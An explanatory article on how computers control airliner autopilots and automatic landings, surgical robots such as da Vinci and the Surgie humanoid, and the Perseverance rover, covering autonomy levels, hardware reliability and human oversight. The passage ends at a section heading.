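# Computers that fly aircraft, assist surgery and drive on Mars: what they decide, how reliable they are and who oversees them

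## Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Computers now control machines in several kinds of work where a mistake can kill someone or wreck irreplaceable equipment. Autopilots hold an airliner's height and heading for most of a flight and can land it in fog. Surgical robots move instruments inside patients' bodies, usually while a surgeon steers them. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, chooses its own route between rocks, and its operators on Earth learn the result later.

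A wrong film recommendation does little harm. Work becomes high-stakes when the harm is irreversible, when there is little time to correct an error, or when a person or a unique asset is at risk, and the mixture differs from field to field. An airliner a few metres above the runway meets all these conditions, with hundreds of people aboard and only seconds in which to act. A surgeon who nicks an artery has somewhat longer to respond but cannot undo the cut. A rover can usually stop and wait for a day, so time is seldom the problem, but no mechanic will ever reach it. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that built and operates Perseverance, treat risk as the main constraint on any change to the multi-billion-dollar mission (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*).

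### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

All these machines measure something, compute a response, carry it out, and then measure again. An autopilot's altitude hold is about the simplest example.

Suppose the crew has set a height of 3,000 metres and a gust has pushed the aircraft down to 2,970. A sensor measures the outside air pressure, which the computer converts into a height. The program subtracts that height from the target to get an error of 30 metres, then multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain, to get a rate of climb. With a gain of 0.1 per second, the rate is 3 metres per second. Motors move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, until the aircraft climbs at that rate. The cycle repeats many times a second. The rate falls to 2 metres per second when the error is 20 metres and to 1 when it is 10, so the aircraft approaches its target height gradually and doesn't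 overshoot. In this idealised version, the error after *t* seconds is 30 × e^(−0.1*t*) metres, which is about 11 metres after ten seconds and 1.5 metres after thirty. Real autopilots add further terms and limits to the same basic method.

People chose the target, the gain and the limits beforehand. The program cannot check whether 3,000 metres is a sensible height, and if the pressure reading is wrong, it will steer accurately to the wrong height.

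Delay also affects control, because a command that reaches the elevator late corrects an error that the aircraft no longer has. The behaviour of this simple loop depends on the gain multiplied by the delay. Above roughly 0.37 the aircraft overshoots its target, and above roughly 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. A slow altitude loop with a gain of 0.1 per second can therefore tolerate several seconds of delay. The loops that steady an aircraft's nose work far faster, and at a gain of 10 per second the swings start to grow once the delay passes 0.16 seconds.

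### Three properties that people often run together

**Automation**, such as altitude hold, is a machine carrying out a task by rules and targets that people set beforehand. **Autonomy** is a machine's authority and ability to choose among actions without asking a person, and the term is meaningful only for a stated task. **Learned software** gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. To train an image classifier, for instance, engineers feed it thousands of labelled pictures while a procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

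A machine can have automation, autonomy or machine learning without the other two. An airliner's automatic landing system is highly automated but uses no machine learning, and the crew chooses the runway beforehand. A classifier that marks suspicious spots on medical scans may be learned end to end but have no authority, because a doctor reviews the marks and decides what to do.

The Perseverance rover performs one task autonomously without machine learning. Since February 2026 it has been able to work out its own position by comparing a panorama from its cameras with a map made from orbit. Nash and colleagues describe how the program turns the panorama into an overhead view, slides that view across the map and scores the fit at each position. Engineers specified every step, but the rover adopts the new position without confirmation from Earth once the result passes a set of automatic checks.

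The label "AI" blurs these distinctions. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the rover's obstacle avoidance as AI and reports that 88 per cent of its driving is autonomous. A reader cannot tell from the label alone whether the software learned from data or what it is allowed to do without being asked. Both matter for safety, because the ways engineers can check software depend on how it was developed, and the effects of an unnoticed error depend on what the software is allowed to do.

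### Levels of autonomy

Engineers had a published scale of automation levels for road vehicles by 2016, but there was none for medical robots. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for medical robots in *Medical robotics*, as "one possible framework". The examples in the table come from that paper.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A robot that scales the surgeon's hand movements |
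| 1: robot assistance | The person steers continuously; the robot guides or restrains | "Virtual fixtures", software limits on where a tool can move |
| 2: task autonomy | The person starts a task, watches, and steps in if needed | A robot that sews a line of stitches where the surgeon indicated |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot draws up strategies; the person selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that adjusts itself to the wearer's intended movement |
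| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" working under a senior surgeon |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed | None; in 2017 this was science fiction |

The step from level 1 to level 2 is the clearest. At level 1 the surgeon controls the robot continuously, while at level 2 the surgeon gives separate commands, such as start and stop. Level 3 is less clear. By definition, a person chooses or approves a strategy at this level, but the wearer of a powered leg, which is classed at level 3, walks without approving anything. The scale seems to combine two measures here, who makes the plan and how closely anyone is watching, and one can rise without the other. A higher level also does not mean a harder or more dangerous job. The leg is ranked above the stitching robot, which has to handle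 soft, shifting tissue inside a patient.

Yang and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty, warning that level 3 can pose very different technical and regulatory problems in a home-assistance robot than in a surgical one, because medical robots cover an almost limitless range of tasks, settings and risks.

A single autonomy level for a whole machine is even more misleading. Perseverance steers around rocks without human help, which would put it high on any scale, but people on Earth choose its destinations, and until 2026 they also had to tell it where it was. The rover tracks its movement by comparing successive camera images, and small errors add up. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), its estimated position could be off by as much as 35 metres after a long drive, enough for the software to end a drive early because hazardous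 ground might be close. Mapping specialists then matched a panorama to the orbital map by hand and sent the position back, which could take a day or more. An average autonomy level would hide the fact that this manual task was largely what limited the rover's record for driving without human review, 699.9 metres over three Martian days.

### Are these machines supercomputers?

The computers that fly aircraft, assist surgery and drive on Mars have modest hardware, even by the standards of an old phone.

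| Machine | Processor | Clock speed | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance, main computer | RAD750 | 133 MHz | 1 |
| Airbus A380, primary flight control computer | PowerPC 755 | 66–98 MHz | 1 |
| Smartphone of the mid-2010s | Snapdragon 801 | 2.36 GHz | 4 |
| LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026 | LX2 | 1.55 GHz | 13,789,440 |

The rover's processor has a clock speed of 133 MHz, meaning it takes 133 million basic steps each second. Nash and colleagues list the rover's working memory as 128 megabytes, against about 1.55 gigabytes for the phone chip. NASA's *Rover Components* page gives higher figures for the RAD750, "up to" 200 MHz and 256 megabytes. The clock speeds may be compatible, since NASA's figure is a maximum, but the memory figures differ. The phone chip is far ahead on either set of figures. Perseverance also carries the same phone chip in the radio unit that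 once relayed data to the small helicopter Ingenuity, and JPL says the chip is more than 100 times as fast as the rover's main computers.

LineShine, the supercomputer in the last row, has a slower clock than the phone but can do far more calculations per second because nearly 14 million cores work at once. TOP500 (2026), the organisation that ranks supercomputers, measured it at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion arithmetic operations per second. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that LineShine kept first place in the November list and drew 42.22 megawatts. That is some 380,000 times the roughly 110 watts that the Perseverance rover's nuclear generator supplied at launch.

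Aerospace engineers use supercomputers on the ground for work such as simulating airflow. Aerospace America reported in 2019 that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had finished an airflow simulation of 6.5 billion elements in four days, where an ordinary cluster had needed almost three months. That is fast for a simulation, but a control loop needs small calculations that finish on time in every cycle.

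### What matters more than speed

A spacecraft's computer must first of all survive radiation. A fast particle passing through a chip can flip a stored 0 to a 1, and long exposure damages the chip itself. Nash and colleagues compared the rover's two kinds of processor by simulating conditions close to the worst in a high Earth orbit. The RAD750 had about 13 upsets a day, and its error-correcting memory repaired them all. The phone chip had about 4,313 and repaired none. The simulation did not reproduce conditions on Mars, but the gap is wide enough to explain why NASA accepts the slower RAD750. Big Think quotes NASA's Matt Lemke as saying "It can be upset, but it won't fail" about the same computer in 2014, when the agency had picked it for the Orion crew capsule.

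JPL wanted the phone chip's speed for the map-matching program, but the chip had faults on Mars. In January 2025, two runs on identical data gave positions one millimetre apart. A difference that small is harmless to a rover, but identical inputs should give identical outputs, so something in the hardware was corrupting data. Memory tests that summer found 15 faulty bits, then 20, then 27. This type of memory holds each bit as a tiny electric charge and renews it about every 64 milliseconds. Radiation had probably made some cells leak their charge before it was renewed.

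To remedy this, the engineers had the fast chip do the calculation and the slower RAD750 check the result. The program now avoids memory known to be faulty and runs at least twice, and the RAD750 accepts the answer only if the runs agree within set tolerances, initially 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first run failed because of a corrupted image. The next two agreed, and the rover changed its estimated position by 1.27 metres and cut the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5 metres.

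Airliners fly under much more atmosphere, and predictable timing matters more for them. A flight control program must meet a deadline in every cycle, and the altitude example shows what happens when corrections arrive late. If the deadline is 10 milliseconds, a processor that always takes 5 is better than one that usually takes 1 and occasionally takes 50. Engineers therefore calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take. Rocha, Silva and colleagues write that certification at the highest level of criticality includes this analysis, and that the analysis is possible only on hardware with predictable timing.

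Modern chips make it hard to predict how long a program will take. They gain much of their speed by guessing which data the program will need next and by letting several cores share one memory, so the time for a given step depends on what the rest of the chip is doing. Aventini, Degot and colleagues, in *Adoption of Multicore Platforms in VTOL Avionics Systems*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters, write that unpredictable designs and undocumented features make worst-case times hard to compute. Measurement alone cannot establish the worst case, because the slowest run observed may not be the slowest possible. Souyris (2010) describes how Airbus moved from a method based on measurement to one that derives an upper bound by analysing the program. The need for a guaranteed bound depends on the task, much as autonomy does. It is weaker for some other avionics software, which Souyris notes can tolerate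 rare delays.

Every change to trusted software also means checking again that the whole system still works, and a simple, familiar computer keeps that checking manageable. Preparing the map-matching program for use would have taken just as long with a faster processor. Nash and colleagues report that updating the rover's command dictionary and re-testing the ground system took nine months. The team first ran the program on old Mars images, then on new ones without passing the result to navigation, and only then let it change the rover's position estimate.

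NASA is trying to make spaceflight computers faster while keeping them resistant to radiation. Its High Performance Spaceflight Computing project, a partnership with the chipmaker Microchip, has produced a radiation-hardened processor with a design goal of up to 100 times the capacity of current spaceflight computers. JPL began testing it in February 2026. In May, JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reported early indications of 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, but the processor still faced months of radiation, heat and shock tests and had yet to be certified for spaceflight. By late October, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026), Microchip had reported a test to a total dose of 200 kilorads, twice the rating on the processor's product page. Total-dose tests help show how long the chip will last, but how often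 a single particle will cause an error has to be measured separately.

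## Surgical robots that copy a surgeon or follow an approved plan

Surgical robots have also run on modest computers. *Robotic assisted minimally invasive surgery*, a 2009 description of the da Vinci robot, says the computer in the robot's control console is roughly as powerful as five Pentium 300 processors, desktop chips of the late 1990s. That was enough because the surgeon makes the decisions and the computer only has to turn hand movements into instrument movements. Engineers call this **teleoperation**, in which a machine copies a person's movements or follows their commands in real time.

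Intuitive, a Californian company, makes the da Vinci. Intuitive (2026) reported about 3,153,000 da Vinci operations in 2025, up from 2,683,000 in 2024, in preliminary, unaudited figures. In October, Intuitive (2026) reported that 12,094 of the machines were installed and that third-quarter operations were up about 14 per cent on a year earlier.

A smaller group of surgical machines can cut or drill without continuous steering. The surgeon approves a plan, starts the machine and watches while it works.

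### How da Vinci turns a hand movement into a cut

The surgeon makes three or four small incisions. A rod with two cameras goes through one, and long, thin instruments go through the others. The surgeon then sits at a console, where each eye sees a different camera's picture, which gives a sense of depth. The surgeon puts the thumb and index finger of each hand into loops on a jointed controller and pinches them together to close the jaws of an instrument.

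The computer reads the position of the controllers, removes tremor, scales the movement down and works out how each motor must turn. The surgeon watches the result, compares it with the target by eye and corrects it, whereas an autopilot makes that comparison itself.

Scaling divides the surgeon's hand movements by a set ratio. At 3 to 1, a hand movement of 30 millimetres moves the instrument tip by 10, and a slip of 1.5 millimetres becomes one of 0.5. The drawback is that the hand must move 180 millimetres to move the tip by 60. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues*, a 2011 review, gives 5 to 1 as the strongest setting.

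Scaling also shrinks tremor, but not always enough. Surgeons' hands shake by about 182 micrometres on average, according to measurements quoted in *Microsurgery Robots*, while the finest microsurgery requires an accuracy of up to 25 micrometres. Scaling at 3 to 1 would still leave about 61 micrometres of tremor. Robots therefore also use a low-pass filter, which lets slow movements through and weakens fast ones. The 2011 review puts da Vinci's threshold at 6 hertz, or six shakes a second. The simplest filter with that threshold would pass almost 99 per cent of a deliberate movement at 1 hertz and about half of a tremor at 10 hertz. It would also delay the deliberate movement by about 26 milliseconds. More elaborate filters suppress more of the tremor, but heavy filtering tends to make the instruments feel sluggish.

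The computer must also account for the incision. An instrument passes through the wall of the abdomen at one point, and if that point moves, the shaft drags on the tissue, so the shaft can only slide, turn and pivot there. When the tip is 150 millimetres inside the body, a pivot of 5 degrees moves it by about 13 millimetres. Pivoting also reverses the direction of movement, so the outer end has to go left for the tip to go right. The computer corrects for this so that the tip follows the surgeon's hand. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, explain that da Vinci fixes the pivot mechanically. Once the team has lined up the arm with the incision, the software does not have to find the pivot or hold it in place.

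A sensor in the console detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer, but not whether the surgeon is paying attention. On the original model, it consists of four flashing lights on one side of the viewer and four light detectors on the other, according to dVRK's *da Vinci Head Sensor*, part of the documentation for a research kit that uses da Vinci hardware. If the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, the robot's arms lock in place, as Intuitive's *Problem Solver* explains.

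None of these functions involves judging anatomy, so if the surgeon mistakes one duct for another, the robot will cut the wrong one.

### What da Vinci 5 adds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the newest model, da Vinci 5, in March 2024, and Clarke (2025) reported its European approval in July 2025. The robot's force-feedback instruments needed separate clearance in Europe, which Intuitive announced on 8 September 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

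Surgeons using earlier models had to judge largely by eye how hard they were pulling on tissue. The new instruments measure the force about 1,000 times a second. Motors in the hand controllers reproduce it so the surgeon can feel it, and a gauge on the display shows it. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe* reports Intuitive's claim that the technology could make surgery gentler and improve outcomes. Four of the six studies cited for this claim are conference presentations, so the evidence is still limited.

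Intuitive also says da Vinci 5 has 10,000 times the computing power of the da Vinci Xi, an earlier model. The extra power supports the force display, video replay and future software that may recognise what the camera sees. The surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments.

### Machines that carry out an approved plan

Bone is the easiest tissue to cut according to a plan, because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Think Surgical's TSolution One robot prepares bone for knee and hip implants. Its software drafts a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon checks the plan. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.

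Before the robot can start, the team must locate the bone by recording several points on it and matching them to the same points in the scan. If *p* is a point in the scan and *q* the same point on the patient, the computer calculates the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that bring *Rp* + *t* as close as possible to *q* across all the points, usually by minimising the sum of the squared distances. If the rotation is wrong by 1 degree, a cut 100 millimetres from the centre of rotation will be misplaced by 1.7 millimetres, however accurately the robot mills it.

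Other systems let the surgeon hold the saw and move it freely inside a planned boundary, with motors that resist when it reaches the edge. In a simple version, the resistance is proportional to the overshoot. At 20 newtons per millimetre, an overshoot of half a millimetre meets a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The surgeon still chooses where to cut inside the boundary, how fast to go and when to stop.

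*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes several machines that do part of a task by themselves and places each on a six-level scale adapted from one by Yang and colleagues. The table shows how little the machines decide once treatment starts.

| Machine | Where the plan comes from | What the machine does during treatment | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
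| AquaBeam, for the prostate | A treatment map made with ultrasound and a camera | Moves a water jet that removes the mapped tissue | 2 |
| TMINI, for the knee | A plan based on a CT scan | Corrects a handheld tool for movements of the surgeon's hand | 2 |
| TSolution One, for the knee and hip | Software drafts it for the patient's anatomy | Mills the bone | 3 |
| Mona Lisa, for prostate biopsy | Software proposes it and the doctor can change it | Positions the needle guide and a stopper that limits depth | 3 |
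| ARTAS iX, for hair transplants | Software maps the hair follicles | Tracks each follicle, adjusts for the patient's movement and lines up the tool | 3 |

The hair-transplant robot has to work out the most during treatment because its target moves. It adjusts where the tool goes but does not choose a different treatment. AquaBeam removes far more tissue than a biopsy needle but ranks lower because its software does not draft the plan.

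Some procedures without a conventional incision follow the same pattern. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, describes lasers that reshape the eye in a programmed sequence after the surgeon has set the parameters and positioned the eye. In radiosurgery, which destroys a target with focused radiation, a machine delivers a dose that clinicians have planned. They supervise and can intervene, but no one steers the beam by hand.

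*Surgery 4.0* places bone milling at level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do. Level 3 seems the better fit, because Lee and colleagues reserve level 4 for robots that select the best plan themselves, update it during the operation and can finish without the surgeon's help. Milling a cavity from an approved drawing is a much narrower task.

### How many cleared robots work by themselves

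Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Forty-two were at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. Four were at level 2, three were at level 3, and none were at level 4 or 5.

These figures count products and don't measure how often surgeons use each one. Da Vinci counts as a single level 1 system however many operations it is used for. The count also leaves out radiotherapy robots, because the definition required an instrument that enters the body. One researcher did the screening alone. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon has direct and continuous control of all of them. That description does not easily fit the seven machines at levels 2 and 3.

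The FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, and it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and measuring distances. Manufacturers advertised it for three more, including the hair-transplant robot, but didn't mention it in the FDA summaries. Robots with more autonomy tended to have more clinical evidence. All three level 3 robots had clinical test data in their files, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1.

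*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still repeats the shares of 86 per cent for level 1 and 6 per cent for level 3. It gives suturing as an example of what level 3 robots can do, but the three level 3 robots in the original count mill bone, guide biopsy needles and harvest hair follicles.

### Surgie, a humanoid robot that a surgeon steers

In July 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robot, nicknamed Surgie, was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid about 1.5 metres tall. A surgeon at a console operated it with two jointed hand controllers and watched through a stereo headset. The setup was much like da Vinci's, except that the robot held instruments designed for human hands.

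This made the pivot at the incision much harder to maintain. Da Vinci has a mechanical pivot, but Surgie had to locate each incision using printed markers and a camera in its head, then coordinate its arm joints to keep the instrument's shaft passing through that point. The pigs' breathing and slight movements of the robot's base kept shifting the pivot, and small errors in locating it grew along the length of the instrument.

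Liang and colleagues measured the robot's precision by having the instrument tip trace simple shapes. On average, the tip strayed 1.3 millimetres from a straight line and 10.4 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres across. Surgical robots in clinical use achieve about 1 millimetre. The figure for the line understates the error, because the team compared each path with the straight line that fitted it best, so a perfectly straight path in the wrong place would have counted as having no error.

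They also compared the humanoid with da Vinci robots and handheld instruments in two bench tests, in which each participant used all three in random order. In the first test, 18 participants, 12 of them novices, moved rubber rings between pegs. Their weighted error scores averaged 7.0 by hand, 4.5 with the humanoid and 4.6 with a research version of da Vinci. The humanoid was the slowest, at 75 seconds per trial, compared with 64 by hand and 43 with da Vinci.

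The second test was a standard training exercise in which 13 surgeons transferred six pegs across a board and back. They took 878 seconds on average by hand, 560 with the humanoid and 118 with a da Vinci Xi. The five senior surgeons were faster, but their times fell in the same order, at 450, 273 and 78 seconds.

These results support the case for the robot as a tool, since the same people did the same work faster and with fewer errors on da Vinci, although it made no decisions for them. However, the results probably overstate its advantage over ordinary keyhole surgery. The handheld tools had jointed tips, participants had about five minutes to practise with them, and the average time was almost three times the exercise's usual limit of 300 seconds. Peg and ring tasks also test only dexterity. A patient's outcome also depends on decisions about whether to operate, what to cut and how to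 deal with bleeding, and a teleoperated robot leaves all of those to the surgeon.

The same senior surgeon worked at the console in both pig operations. The surgeon actively controlled the robot for 56 minutes in the first and 32 in the second, excluding interruptions. The team had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team closed the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. The second pig had minor bleeding and some spilled bile, which the team controlled. The team did not have to switch to conventional surgery in either operation. Four members of the surgical team rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

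Much of the publicity made the robots sound more independent and capable than this. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* says that surgeons "just handed the scalpel" to the robots and that two of them "finished the operation solo", despite the word "teleoperated" in its headline. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* credits the robots in its headline, but the article explains that human surgeons controlled every movement.

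Part of the confusion came from UC San Diego's release, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, which attributes the second operation to two robots working side by side. Liang and colleagues report that a second robot briefly held the camera and some tissue in the first operation, and that a person did most of the assisting in both. The release also quotes Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, as saying that the humanoid is just as precise as a specialised surgical robot, but the bench measurements contradict this.

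A separate experiment at Johns Hopkins University tested a humanoid as a surgeon's assistant, again with a person in control. Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, write that the operator met the cognitive demands of the job "for now". Both studies tested whether a humanoid body can do the physical work, whereas the Johns Hopkins system SRT-H learned to carry out steps of gallbladder removal by itself on organs outside the body.

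### Operating from a distance

A surgeon who can steer a robot from a console beside the patient could also steer it from another city, and the San Diego team hopes eventually to reach remote communities this way. Distance adds delay but gives the robot no more authority.

Surgie's delay between hand and instrument was already about 156 milliseconds with the surgeon nearby, slightly above the 150 that Liang and colleagues cite as desirable. If an instrument is moving at 20 millimetres a second when the surgeon's hand stops, it will travel about 3 millimetres further. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a distance of 5,000 kilometres adds at least 25 milliseconds to the command and another 25 to the returning picture. At the same speed, the instrument would travel one more millimetre before the surgeon could see a problem and react. Real networks add further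 delays, which are harder for a surgeon to allow for because they vary.

Da Vinci 5 has a remote function called Telepresence, which lets a doctor elsewhere watch an operation, talk to the team and point at things with a cursor. The surgeon at the console keeps control of the instruments.

A remote operation would also need skilled people beside the patient. In San Diego, surgeons and surgical trainees placed the ports, and the bedside assistant cleaned the camera and adjusted the instruments. If a connection failed, the robot could hold still, but someone in the room would have to stop any bleeding. Remote control could let a specialist operate on patients at a small hospital, but with today's robots the hospital would still need a surgical team.

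## Autopilots and automatic landing in airliners

An airliner's crew enters a plan, checks it, starts the automation and watches it, somewhat like a surgeon using a bone-milling robot. Unlike the surgeon, the crew often has to change the plan during the flight because of weather or other traffic.

A pilot takes off by hand and can switch on the autopilot once the aircraft is a few hundred feet up, according to Fly Away Simulation, a website for users of flight simulators. The autopilot then usually flies the climb, the cruise and the early descent. Either the pilot or the autopilot may fly the approach, and the pilot usually lands the aircraft.

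Airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by the DOT Office of Inspector General. The office later told the Senate that senior FAA officials estimate automation is in use for 90 per cent of flight time. The share must vary a good deal with the length of the flight, since ten minutes of hand flying is 17 per cent of a one-hour trip and less than 2 per cent of a ten-hour one.

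### Three layers of automation

Fly-by-wire computers control the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. In older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to these surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors turn the movement of the stick into an electrical signal, and computers calculate how far each surface should move. They move the surfaces less at high speed because the force of the air on a surface grows with the square of the airspeed. At twice the speed, about a quarter of the deflection produces the same force. On some aircraft, the computers also limit the pilot's commands, for example to prevent a stall.

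The **autopilot** and **autothrust** form the next layer. Pilots set a heading, a height, a speed or a rate of climb on a panel below the windscreen. The autopilot steers the aircraft to those targets, and the autothrust adjusts the engines. In level flight, the autopilot usually holds the height and the autothrust holds the speed. In many climbs, the engines stay at a fixed power while the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose.

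The **flight management system** supplies targets for a whole flight. Before departure the crew enters the route as a list of waypoints, along with the aircraft's weight, the winds and any limits on height or speed. The system uses these to calculate, among other things, where to begin the descent. An aircraft that has to lose 10,000 metres on a 3-degree slope must start descending about 190 kilometres out, or a little earlier with a tailwind.

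The crew can depart from the programmed route at any time. If a controller asks for a turn to the west, a pilot dials in the new heading, and the autopilot holds that heading until the crew sets it to follow the route again.

A wrong entry causes the same trouble as a wrong pressure reading in altitude hold. For the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, a group of regulators, industry specialists and researchers reviewed accidents, incidents and normal flights worldwide. They found that typing errors, combined with errors in cross-checking, could take aircraft well off their intended path and lead to accidents. To catch such errors, one pilot normally checks what the other has entered.

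### Why pilots must know the active mode

An autopilot mode is the rule the autopilot is following at a given moment. Several modes change without anyone touching a control, as commonly happens when the aircraft levels off after a climb.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 3,000 metres. A pilot dials in that height and selects a climb rate of 10 metres per second. The autopilot is now in vertical speed mode with altitude capture armed, which means altitude capture will take over when the aircraft gets close enough to 3,000 metres. The autopilot has to start levelling off before it reaches that height, because the aircraft would overshoot if it climbed at 10 metres per second all the way up.

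To level off from a climb rate *v* with a gentle vertical deceleration *a*, an aircraft needs a height of *v*²/2*a*. If it is climbing at 10 metres per second towards 3,000 metres and decelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres, so altitude capture begins at 2,900 metres and takes 20 seconds. The autopilot then switches to altitude hold. A line of short labels at the top of each pilot's main display shows which mode is active and which is armed.

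Now suppose the controller changes the instruction during the capture, when the aircraft is at 2,975 metres and still climbing at 5 metres per second. The pilot dials in the new height. On some airliners, this cancels the capture and returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode at the current rate. If the new height is 4,000 metres, the aircraft climbs towards it at half the rate the pilot first chose. If it is 2,900 metres, the aircraft keeps climbing away from it. A pilot who believes the capture is still running will wrongly expect the aircraft to level off.

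Mode confusion has contributed to accidents, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that it still occurred. The group recommended more training in the short term and, in the longer term, fewer and simpler modes with clearer signals when the mode changes.

### An automatic landing in fog, step by step

An automatic landing uses the same layers with more precise guidance. The pilots choose the runway, check the reported visibility, tune the radio aids, slow the aircraft and extend the flaps and landing gear. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second (about 136 knots) on the usual 3-degree slope loses about 3.7 metres of height every second.

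1. **Following the beam.** Most automatic landings rely on the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio transmitters beside the runway. One transmitter sends two overlapping beams with different tones, one slightly to each side of the centreline. The tones are equally strong on the centreline, so a difference tells the autopilot which way to steer. Another pair of beams gives the correct slope in the same way. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) also covers landings with GLS, in which a ground station corrects the aircraft's satellite position.

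2. **Continuing or going around.** The next step depends on how well the aircraft can cope with a fault. A fail-operational landing system can finish the landing after any single component fails. Its crew uses an **alert height**, at most 200 feet (61 metres) above the runway. If a relevant part fails above that height, they abandon the approach and climb away. Below it, the system can complete the landing, although the pilots may still choose to climb away. A fail-passive system does not disturb the flight path when it fails, but it may be unable to land the aircraft. Its crew uses a **decision height**, usually no lower than 50 feet (15 metres), by which they must see enough to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway.

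3. **The flare.** Near the ground, the autopilot raises the nose to soften the landing. It needs a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, because air pressure is too imprecise a guide this low. A simple flare rule sets the descent rate to 0.6 + 0.2*h* metres per second, where *h* is the height in metres. At 15 metres the rate is 3.6 metres per second, close to the approach rate, and it falls to 0.6 at touchdown about nine seconds later. The constant 0.6 matters. Without it, the aircraft would approach the runway ever more slowly, as the altitude hold approaches its target, and in theory never touch down.

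4. **Straightening up.** In a crosswind the nose points partly into the wind, so the autopilot has to turn the aircraft parallel to the runway before the wheels touch. Norden, in *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, an article from 2011 in Airbus's safety magazine, describes an approach on which the modes for this turn and for cutting the engine power both engaged at 30 feet.

5. **The rollout.** On the runway, the system keeps following the centreline beam until the aircraft slows to taxi speed. Norden gives an example from Taipei in which the touchdown was normal but a disturbed beam then pulled the aircraft left and right, and the crew had to disconnect the autopilot and steer.

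Airbus has to allow for weight, balance, wind, airfield altitude and runway slope, among other things, when tuning its automatic landing systems. It certifies its aircraft to land automatically with all engines running or with one out.

### How little the pilots may see

Regulators sort low-visibility landings into categories. They express visibility as runway visual range, the distance at which pilots should be able to see the runway markings or lights, based on readings from instruments beside the runway. The table gives the lowest values usually allowed in the US. Those for Categories II and III come from the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018).

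| Category | Lowest decision height | Lowest visual range at touchdown | What the pilots must see before landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet (61 m) | 1,800 feet (about 550 m) | The runway or its lights |
| II | 100 feet (30 m) | 1,000 feet (about 300 m) | The runway or its lights |
| III, fail-passive | 50 feet (15 m) | 600 feet (175 m) | Enough to confirm the touchdown point |
| III, fail-operational landing and rollout | Usually none; an alert height applies | 300 feet (75 m) | Nothing |

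The FAA allows automatic landings with as little as 300 feet (about 90 metres) of visual range, at which a pilot moving at 70 metres per second sees about one second ahead. The pilots do not need to see the runway to touch down, but they need this much visibility to find the turn-off and taxi by eye. The limit rises to 400 feet if the rollout system is fail-passive, meaning that it disconnects after a failure and leaves the pilot to steer. That is the least visibility a pilot needs to keep the aircraft straight by hand at speed.

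The airport, the aircraft and the crew each have a minimum visibility for landing, and the highest of the three applies. If the crew may land with a visual range of 300 feet but the runway's guidance supports landings only down to 600 feet, the minimum is 600 feet. The airport must have a good guidance beam, suitable lighting and visibility sensors. The aircraft needs the right equipment and maintenance, and the crew needs training and authorisation for the category of landing.

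According to Norden, some Airbus aircraft had navigation units with out-of-date tables of magnetic variation, the angle between true and magnetic north. An error of 2 or 3 degrees was enough to spoil the steering, so Airbus published a yearly list of airports where those aircraft could not land automatically.

Older documents divide Category III into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc. The FAA dropped those labels in 2011, and ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, removed them from its manual too.

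### From the gyroscope to the first automatic landings

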